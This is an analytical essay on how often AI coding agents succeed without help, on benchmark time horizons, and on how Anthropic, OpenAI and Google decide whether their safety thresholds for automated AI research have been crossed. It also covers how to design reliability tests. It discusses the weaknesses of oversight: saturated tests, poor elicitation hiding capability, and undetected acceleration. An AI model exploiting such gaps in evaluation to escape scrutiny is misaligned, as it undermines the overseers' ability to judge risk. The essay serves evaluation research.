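The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use coding agents, and from a follow-up published under the same title on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the follow-up's main results. Of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

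The type of work affected the success rate more than those seven months of progress did. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. Even 79% is low for unchecked work. Under the simple rule for skipping checks, 79% is high enough only if a check costs more than about a fifth of the loss from a failure, but a missed fault in a large training run can cost far more than five checks.

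For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If that removed 30 of every 100 tasks, a 46% success rate among the other 70 would mean about 32 successes, and the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the new figures are not a direct continuation of the September ones.

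The second estimate is the time a person would have needed, which OpenAI uses as a stand-in for difficulty. Barry estimates that only 80% of METR researchers' guesses about task length are within a factor of four of the truth. OpenAI's bands are only a factor of two wide, so similar errors would put many tasks in the wrong band and make the bands look more alike than they are.

Changes in what researchers delegate can also bias the trend, as OpenAI warned. From January to August, agents did notably more monitoring of training runs, which they are good at. If agents only monitored training runs and worked on serving code, raising the share of monitoring from 10% to 40% would lift the average success rate from 30% to 47%, even if agents got no better at either. The bias can also go the other way. If agents then improved by ten percentage points at both, but researchers trusted them with more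 work on serving code and the share of monitoring fell to 20%, the average would fall from 47% to 46%. Applying October's success rates to March's mix of tasks would remove much of this bias, if OpenAI had classified the tasks finely enough.

An agent may have needed help on a run even if nobody intervened. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. A researcher running four agents has less time to step in, and one who is paying less attention may also accept worse work. Researchers can also make the opposite error by interrupting a run that would have succeeded without help.

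People often finish the job when an agent can't. In the September data, people had stepped in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so total successes at that length were more than twice what agents achieved alone. Researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

OpenAI's Performance Factory uses agents to investigate changes that have made ChatGPT slower. Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026) reports that the agents carried out more than 1,700 investigations in just over three months and found the cause in over 600. About 400 of those cases led to a proposed fix, but engineers shipped only about 15 fixes exactly as the agents had written them. About 50 shipped fixes matched or drew on the agents' suggestions.

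The figure of 15 shows that OpenAI had delegated much more of the diagnosis than of the repair, a difference that a single success rate for "performance work" would hide. The figure is not a success rate, because engineers may have had good reasons to solve a problem differently or leave it alone.

### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

In a November article, Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do at work. At 80% success, the horizons implied by models' ECI scores are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Naam (2026) had already made a sceptical case about self-improving AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

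Naam also compares the internal horizons with that of the best model available on 1 September, which is 26.7 hours by the ECI conversion. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. If Naam used the same internal horizons to calculate the ratios of 33 and 41, the models the companies were using had benchmark horizons of about 6.6 hours at OpenAI and 6.2 hours at Google.

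Google's safety report on its latest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it does find that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check of the 12-minute figure. The table uses each band's geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and METR's logistic curve through the two resulting points.

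| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

October's 16 minutes is close to Naam's figure. The table also shows why Naam found such slow growth. The 80% horizon rose by less than a third in seven months, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would have given a 3.9-fold rise.

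The 80% figures, however, are sensitive to small changes in the data. Success rates in both bands are far below 80%, so the curve has to extend a long way beyond the data. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16. The worse result would give a longer horizon because it makes the curve steeper. Errors in the estimated human times flatten the curve and shorten the 80% horizon. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive, since October's success rate in the shorter band was close to 50%.

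One of the three objections Naam responds to is that ECI may convert benchmark results into time horizons poorly. This objection looks strong for the comparison with the best model. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% horizon of about 107 to 160 hours. But after the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, the reported figure was about a work week. If that is a 50% horizon, the matching 80% horizon is about seven to ten hours, which would lower the ratio from 133 to between 33 and 50. The objection affects the comparison with the models OpenAI was actually using much less, because the 6.6-hour horizon used there is already close to the seven-to-ten-hour range.

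Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. This limits how far the result applies to AI in general, but it doesn't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's work with its own models' scores. Naam criticises Anthropic for not releasing data as detailed as OpenAI's, and the nearest published figure doesn't measure how often agents finish without help. According to The Rundown AI, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, weighted by human working time. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so a task could count even if someone had to help the agent halfway through.

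The third objection is that some of the tasks may have been impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in someone else's system, or to implement an idea that cannot work. METR removes broken tasks from its suite when it finds them, but nobody removes impossible requests from a day's real work. These requests can have a large effect on the 80% horizon. The next table shows the results of refitting the curve without them, assuming that they made up the same share of tasks in both bands.

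| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest | Benchmark figure of 6.6 hours is longer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes | 24 times |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes | 15 times |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes | 9 times |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 78 minutes | 5 times |

Impossible tasks could therefore account for much of the gap, though probably not all of it. Failing at them says little about the agent's ability, but unless researchers can recognise such tasks in advance, they will still delegate them and get failures back.

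The choice of whose hours to count may matter just as much. METR times people who are new to a project, and they can take 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who already know their own systems, OpenAI would list the same task as far shorter than METR would. At the 50% level, which requires the least extrapolation from the data, a work week is 18 times as long as 2.2 hours. Dividing by METR's factor of 5 to 18 would reduce that gap to a factor of 3.6 at most, and could eliminate it.

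So Naam is right that nobody should read METR's hours as the length of job an agent can do alone inside a company. A manager who did so in October would have delegated week-long projects to agents that failed or needed help on most tasks of two to four hours. The ratio of 33 is much less certain, because it depends on an extrapolated curve and two different ways of counting hours. The claim that the gap is widening is weaker still, because internal horizons at 50% success grew somewhat more slowly than METR's, and a change in what researchers delegated could explain the difference.

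### Do longer runs show more ability or more trust?

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy covered a much larger group of users, mostly outside the company. It measured the length of each turn, meaning how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

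That growth was smooth across several model releases. Anthropic argued that if ability alone determined how long runs last, run length should have jumped with each new model. Users may instead have been learning to trust agents with longer jobs, or to describe those jobs better. The higher rate of automatic approval among experienced users fits this explanation. But the rate could also be higher because people who distrust agents tend to give up after a few sessions, which would make the remaining users more trusting on average even if nobody had changed their mind.

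Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The higher success rate makes it more likely that interventions fell because Claude Code improved than because people paid less attention, though easier tasks would produce the same pattern.

The length of a run is therefore weak evidence for either explanation. An agent may run for 45 minutes because it is capable, because the task is large, or because it is stuck while the user is away. To separate ability from trust, Anthropic could track the same users while the model stays the same. Any increase in run length would then have to come from the users, their tasks or the tools. Anthropic could also give a new model to randomly chosen users without telling them, to measure how much the model itself changes run length.

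Interruptions are equally ambiguous. Experienced users interrupted more often than new ones, perhaps because they had switched from checking each step to intervening when something looked wrong. A chart showing only automatic approvals would make these users look much more hands-off than they were.

### METR's trials with software developers

Unlike company logs, METR's trials compared work done with AI to the same kind of work done without it. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers brought 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

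The slowdown result is out of date because the developers used tools from before the current generation of agents. Their mistaken belief still matters when interpreting surveys. In OpenAI's November report, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. This shows how much researchers value agents, but not how much work agents complete without help.

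METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and published an update in February 2026. Developers from the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited developers were an estimated 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) still concludes that the newer models speed developers up, because the raw results probably understate the speedup.

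The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most. If a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, the true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will measure a saving of only about 8%.

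Timing each task also stopped making sense, because many developers were running agents on several tasks at once. If four tasks take an hour each by hand, a developer who gives all four to agents and gets them back two hours later has finished in half the time, but each task appears to have taken two hours instead of one.

Because of these problems, METR is changing the trial and exploring alternatives such as automated analysis of agents' transcripts. The refusals are a sign that developers' habits had changed. Within about a year, some had gone from being slowed down by AI to being unwilling to do certain tasks without it. This shows that they found agents useful, but not that agents could work unsupervised, because a developer may refuse to work without an agent and still read every line it writes.

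### What a log of interventions would have to record

A count of interventions mixes events that mean different things. In one example from Anthropic, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. That counts as one intervention, even though the agent needed only permission. A useful log would distinguish between rescues, approvals, answers to the agent's questions, and changes of mind by the user. It would also record when each one happened, since a correction in the first five minutes often means the instructions were unclear.

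The person delegating a task would have to record, before the run begins, what kind of task it is, how long it would take them, and how serious a failure would be, because the agent's performance may influence any estimate made afterwards. The log would also have to include the version of the model and its tools, and at least a sample of the tasks that people chose to do themselves. Without that sample, a change in which tasks people delegate would look like a change in the agent's ability.

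The log must continue after the agent stops and should record how many minutes someone spent checking the result, what they found, and whether anyone later had to undo the work. Faults can surface after a result looks finished. For example, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

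In these records, a crossing would appear as a sharp fall in checks and rescues for one kind of task, with no rise in faults found later. If later faults also rose, people would have stopped checking too soon. To test whether the remaining checks were still needed, a company could skip a random share of them on low-risk work and inspect the results afterwards.

The log would also need enough tasks of each kind. In its September charts, OpenAI left out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. With 50 independent tasks, a 46% success rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A change from one month to the next would have to be about 20 points to be unlikely to be due to chance. A company with 500 tasks of the same kind per month could detect a change of about six points.

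### A slope or a break?

No published series on unsupervised work clearly shows a sudden shift. OpenAI's November comparison covers only March and October, so it can't distinguish a steady climb from a single jump in July. Its September report covers January to July in more detail and says that success rates "generally increased". The longest runs in Anthropic's study also grew smoothly, but their length reflects trust in the agents at least as much as the agents' ability.

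Use of agents has grown much faster than their success rates. The median researcher at OpenAI used just over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at list prices. Agents' total running time grew less, from 3.1 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per workday, so part of the increase in spending probably came from more expensive models or more computation per hour. OpenAI suggests a shift to more expensive models as one possible cause.

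The share of work that Claude leads at Anthropic changed most sharply, rising from under 1% in February to 26% in August. That could reflect a sudden shift in capability, but the way the measure is defined can also turn gradual improvement into a steep rise. If Claude's contribution to many similar tasks gradually rose from 40% to 60%, all of those tasks would start to count as led by Claude at about the same time. The index also relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so a newer model might rate the same work differently.

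When METR assessed Anthropic's models in October, it found that their benchmark scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. But the assessment had no comparison group, and The Rundown AI notes that Anthropic blacked out much of the material that METR considered most useful. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, argues that the same data also fit a jump with the first Mythos model followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump alone does not fit the data. Because there are so few models, the choice between these readings depends heavily on which ones the analyst includes.

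A METR analysis of how well successive OpenAI models predict text shows a more visible bend, around March 2026. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), also on LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then applied two years of accumulated human research at once, which would explain the bend without any sudden help from AI. If so, the bend reflects when OpenAI put that research to use, not when the underlying progress happened. A model can also improve sharply at predicting text before anyone knows whether it needs human help less often on a four-hour task.

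## How developers and assessors decide that an official threshold has been crossed

Companies have to decide whether their models have crossed a safety threshold even when the data show no clear break. A safety policy sets a yes-or-no threshold on something that changes gradually because the policy has to trigger specific actions. A developer either adds a safeguard before using a model or doesn't, and outsiders can't check a promise to take more care as risk rises. The drawback is that a small difference in measurement can decide whether the company has to act.

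Testing directly for a dangerous level of capability is slow and expensive, so developers usually set a cheaper early-warning test below the threshold. The gap between the two allows for progress made before the next test. Anthropic's October 2024 policy set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or to dramatically accelerate AI progress. An earlier checkpoint was the ability to do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The policy required stronger safeguards to be in place once a model reached the threshold.

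The required margin depends on the pace of progress. Suppose the threshold is 100 points on some scale and models gain five points every three months. The developer tests every three months, the test can be wrong by four points, and safeguards take six months to build. The alarm has to go off at 81 points, which leaves five points for the wait until the next test, ten for building the safeguards and four for error. If progress doubles to ten points every three months, the same alarm could leave the safeguards four and a half months late. If AI research speeds up, the margins for every other danger therefore become too small.

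### How three companies define the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research ..." at no more than five times the cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate at which overall AI capabilities improve.

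The doubling must hold against two rates for periods without significant help from AI: the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain. At double that rate, the yearly gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

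OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches the higher one, "Critical", if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it produces a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and the faster pace lasts several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has a threshold for AI that speeds up progress substantially beyond historical rates, but it doesn't give a number. The previous version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. A separate level covers full automation of any Google team that works on improving AI.

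A company progressing at exactly twice its previous pace would be at Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's fivefold one. It might already have passed OpenAI's lower level, which depends on how much help researchers get rather than how fast the models improve. Whether it had crossed Google's threshold would depend on what Google's assessors consider substantial.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the current policy, Anthropic argues that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It plans to respond to the research threshold with ambitious security projects, comprehensive logging of its AI development, alignment assessments, better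 internal searches for ways around its safeguards, and externally reviewed risk reports. These measures do not include a pause. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but does not commit to following them alone.

### Anthropic's threshold in late 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, publicly stated that AI was speeding up the company's research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", although "less than two" is accurate for that figure.

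In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

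By then Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to tell investors about its risks in a filing. Zinner compares successive versions of that filing, and the table also includes Anthropic's other statements.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| August | AI is speeding up research by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
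| 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has failed to identify an acceleration in time before |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | It has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's expected progress. The words "observe or expect" allow Anthropic to declare the threshold met before any current model shows it, but a decision based on expectation is hard to check. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and its redactions kept METR from describing some of the forecasts. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July policy as current.

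The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment beyond free tokens. It relied on records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

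Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, saying that the details could help other developers speed up. METR could point out where a redaction mattered, but readers have to trust its judgment about the redacted material.

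The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. Anthropic's own determination followed four days later.

### The choices that decide the answer

By METR's figure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. dprkay puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.3. The ratio would have been exactly two if the earlier rate had been 14.5.

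The policy's baseline is the fastest extended progress without significant AI help, which is a tougher standard than METR's 19-month average. If Anthropic's best three generations had improved at 18 points a year, the same recent trend would be an acceleration of only 1.6 times. Brinsa notes that a slower period before late 2025 may have made the later rise look larger. The measured acceleration therefore depends partly on which earlier models an analyst treats as typical and on when AI's help became significant.

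The index leaves even more room for disagreement. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed spread of task difficulty, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The published interval around 1.9 covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. The estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

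The estimate also depends on which of Anthropic's own models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that including recent unreleased models raises it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Those models are also evidence against a single jump with the first Mythos model, which had seemed a defensible reading of the public models alone. An outsider who saw only the public releases would have had good reason to say no, while Anthropic already had evidence to the contrary.

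Attribution matters less under this policy, because automation only has to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. But one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. A stricter policy could require AI alone to double the pace. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.7, short of the required doubling.

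The amount by which AI speeds up individual researchers is a different quantity, and Cotra explains why it must be much larger than two. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each contribute a factor of three per year, for a total of nine. Doubling that pace means reaching 9², or 81, in a year. If computing power still contributes only three, algorithms must contribute 27, which is 3³, so algorithmic progress must be three times as fast.

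Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiments, tripling the pace through labour alone requires nine times as much labour. Cotra uses a range of four to nine to allow for uncertainty, then raises the present figure to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, employees estimated that their own work had sped up 12 times on average. METR regarded these polls as very loose evidence. The similarity between the two figures is suggestive but doesn't confirm Cotra's estimate, which depends on a simple model, and people have misjudged their own speed-up before.

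Cotra's reading is reasonable, but the public evidence doesn't compel it. The central benchmark estimate is slightly below a twofold speedup, and a tougher baseline would lower it. The case is much stronger if the company only has to "expect" a doubling. A company that is already progressing at nearly twice its old pace, and expects its next models to speed up research further, can hardly avoid expecting a doubling.

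### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September, OpenAI announced that, "according to our measurements", it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern by that month. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI itself set the goal and the deadline, did the measuring, and decided that the result was good enough.

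The definition gives no success rate, so a system could technically qualify by completing a few multi-day tasks while failing most others. In the company's own field data from October, agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. This does not contradict the announcement, because work under human direction may include corrections along the way. But a manager cannot use the milestone to tell which tasks an agent can do unsupervised.

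A company also has an incentive to say it has reached a target early, which it can advertise, and to avoid admitting that it has crossed a safety threshold, which brings costs and scrutiny. OpenAI's announcement created no new safety duty. Like OpenAI, Anthropic made the final decision itself, but it had published its criteria beforehand and let an outside organisation examine much of the evidence. A reader can therefore argue that Anthropic applied its definition wrongly, whereas "research intern" is too loose for anyone to show that OpenAI did.

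### Would the tests give warning?

In November, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be below its higher threshold for biology. A model meets that threshold if it can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to creating new chemical or biological weapons. With such a model, a well-funded team could do work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's judgment but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

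Testing one model gives warning about the next only if the next improves by no more than the safety margin allows. That is a risky assumption for an ability that depends on a chain of steps. Suppose a weapons project has ten stages and a model can handle nine. It would fail a test of the whole project, just as a model that can handle two would, but the next release may need only one improvement to succeed. Testing the stages separately would give more warning, provided the evaluators know which stages people can't already complete with other help.

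In the August report's section on misaligned models, Anthropic lists sudden change with scale as a limitation of its analysis. Its filing provides more direct evidence, because the company admits there that it noticed an earlier acceleration only after it had happened, despite having more data about its own research than anyone else. The delay did not require an abrupt jump in a model's abilities. It arose partly because benchmark trends measure finished models, so the research behind a new trend is over by the time the trend is visible.

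The tests still have some use despite Mowshowitz's doubt. Time horizons have grown steadily enough for forecasters to project them with moderate success, so a test of an ability that follows the same trend should give some advance warning. METR's assessment also found a possible early sign. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, but that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could happen soon.

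### Tests, judgment and the benefit of the doubt

The main advantage of a test is that the developer can set it in advance. If a policy specifies the tasks and the pass mark, the company can't easily explain away an inconvenient result, and an outsider can repeat the measurement. Anthropic now writes that it cannot specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. That makes it easier for the company to take unanticipated evidence into account, but also to reach the conclusion that suits it.

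But a saturated test can't rule much out. A LessWrong post in *wunan's Shortform* relays the criticism that all the AI research tests in one Anthropic system card were close to saturation, so they provided very little evidence against an imminent acceleration. Once models pass every test, assessors have to look at other evidence, such as how research is organised, which experiments have become cheap and what the unreleased models can do. METR could consider all of these at Anthropic, where no single score would have been enough.

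Judgments about thresholds also need to be checked. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument did not account for a substantial acceleration before full automation, which became the central question later in the year. Independent experts can also be wrong. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

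Developers can instead treat a threshold as crossed whenever they can't rule it out. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons, although it hadn't established that the model needed them. Developers face the same trade-off when deciding whether to check an agent's work. If missing safeguards would do ten times as much harm as unnecessary ones, acting early does less harm on average once the chance of a crossing exceeds 10%. Under that rule, Anthropic might have had to act on its July models even though most researchers doubted that they had crossed the threshold.

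This approach can trigger unnecessary safeguards when tests are weak. If the tests are saturated, no one can rule out a crossing for any new model, so the threshold no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. A company that expects frequent false alarms also has a reason to promise weaker safeguards at each threshold. Introducing safeguards in stages would reduce the problem, with less demanding measures starting when a crossing is plausible and more demanding ones when it is likely. Anthropic's policy raises the possibility of adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. If such a threshold had existed in July, METR's finding that a crossing was plausible could have been enough to require full logging of AI development. Those records would have helped determine how much of the later acceleration came from AI.

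## How to design a test that detects a crossing

An evaluator testing whether an agent completes day-long software tasks unsupervised at 95% reliability can avoid most disputes over definitions by writing down the important choices before the first run. Anthropic's research threshold was hard to apply partly because its definition left such choices open, including which earlier models to compare with.

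### What to fix in advance

The evaluator first defines the class of tasks, because the result will apply only to work like the work in the test. The class could be bug fixes and new features in existing business software, each taking six to ten hours for someone who already knows the code. A newcomer might need several times as long, so the evaluator has to specify whose hours these are. The evaluator then draws tasks at random from a long list of real requests, because picking ones that look suitable would favour clear, tidy jobs. Taking only one task from each codebase is also best, since agents tend to pass or fail related tasks together. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's 228 tasks come from only 79 families.

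Someone should already have done each task, so that the evaluator knows it is possible. The agent succeeds only if its work passes automatic tests it never saw and a maintainer who doesn't know who wrote the work is willing to merge it unchanged. Deleting data or bypassing a security rule counts as a failure even if the code is good. If a task turns out to be faulty, the evaluator drops it whether the agent passed or failed, because dropping only the ones the agent failed would inflate the result.

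Nobody helps the agent once it has its instructions, so a run fails if the agent stops to wait for an answer. The agent also has a fixed limit on time and money. Within that limit it may try several approaches, but it must choose among them without the evaluator's help.

Evaluators also need a rule for technical breakdowns. In a trial by Khanal and colleagues, three models on free accounts hit their daily usage limits after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones, which inflated their success rates by up to 15%. Evaluators could repeat such runs or count them as failures, but they should decide which before seeing how the agent is doing.

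Before the test, the developer needs a chance to get the agent working properly by writing prompts, choosing tools and sometimes training the model further. This work is called elicitation. A poor set-up can hide a crossing that has already happened, as Carlini's few lines of restart code suggest. The developer does elicitation on separate practice tasks and then freezes the set-up. If the test will inform a decision about delegating work, the evaluator should test the set-up that staff will use. When testing for a dangerous ability, the evaluator should try much harder to get the best out of the model, because a determined user may later find a better set-up.

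The real tasks must stay hidden from the developer and out of the model's training data. An agent with internet access might also look up the maintainers' fix, so the evaluator must block access to it. If the developer learns which hidden tasks the agent failed, adjusts the set-up and tries again, the second result is weaker evidence. Fresh tasks don't fully solve this, because if a developer tests five agents that each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is more than a 20% chance that at least one passes. The developer should therefore publish every attempt.

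### How many tasks

If an agent's true reliability is *q* and the tasks are independent, it passes *n* tasks in a row with probability *q*ⁿ. The evaluator wants an agent at exactly the threshold to have no more than a 5% chance of doing this, which requires

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*q*),

rounded up. That is 59 tasks for 95% reliability and 299 for 99%. An evaluator who allows some failures needs a larger sample. The sample sizes in the table come from Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, who used the same arithmetic to decide how many computer simulations a nuclear safety analysis needs.

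| Failures allowed | Tasks to show 95% | Chance that a 99%-reliable agent passes the 95% test | Tasks to show 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 93% | 773 |
| 4 | 181 | 96% | 913 |

The 59-task test is cheap to run, but nearly half of agents that are 99% reliable will fail it. An agent that is barely 95% reliable will almost always fail, whichever version is used. Hallee and Metzroth recommended the 153-run version for their own work because the smaller samples gave needlessly cautious results.

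The evaluator has to choose a row before starting. Extending a 59-task test to 93 tasks after one failure gives an agent with 95% reliability about a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

Engineers already use this part of the method to demonstrate that products are reliable. A guide from the standards body ASTM describes test plans that set a sample size, a test time and a maximum number of failures. The weak point in applying such plans to agents is the assumption that the tasks are independent.

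### Why repeated runs count for less

A developer with only 20 suitable tasks may want to run each of them ten times. But if the agent fails a task once, it is likely to fail it again, so the later runs add less information. With *n* tasks, *m* runs of each and a correlation *ρ* between runs of the same task, the whole set is worth about

*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent runs. Survey researchers have long used this formula for people in the same household or town, and *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies it to repeated runs of AI coding tasks. If *ρ* is 0.6, the developer's 200 runs are worth about 31. More repeats would hardly help, because a task can never count for more than 1/*ρ* runs, or 1.67 here. Twenty tasks could therefore never be worth more than 33 runs, well short of 59.

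Correlations of this size are realistic. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA. The correlation was 0.77 for an agent built on GPT-5 that attempted each of the 53 easiest questions 64 times. By the formula, its 3,392 runs gave about as much information as 68 independent ones. For a fixed number of runs, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend using as many different tasks as possible. In one of their examples, the standard error of the average was 68% smaller with 100 tasks run four times each than with ten tasks run 40 times each.

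The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to a pass-or-fail test. The correlation may also differ for agents that nearly always succeed. The safest plan is to run 59 different tasks once each, and to repeat some of them separately to learn which kinds of task the agent completes reliably.

### Stopping early

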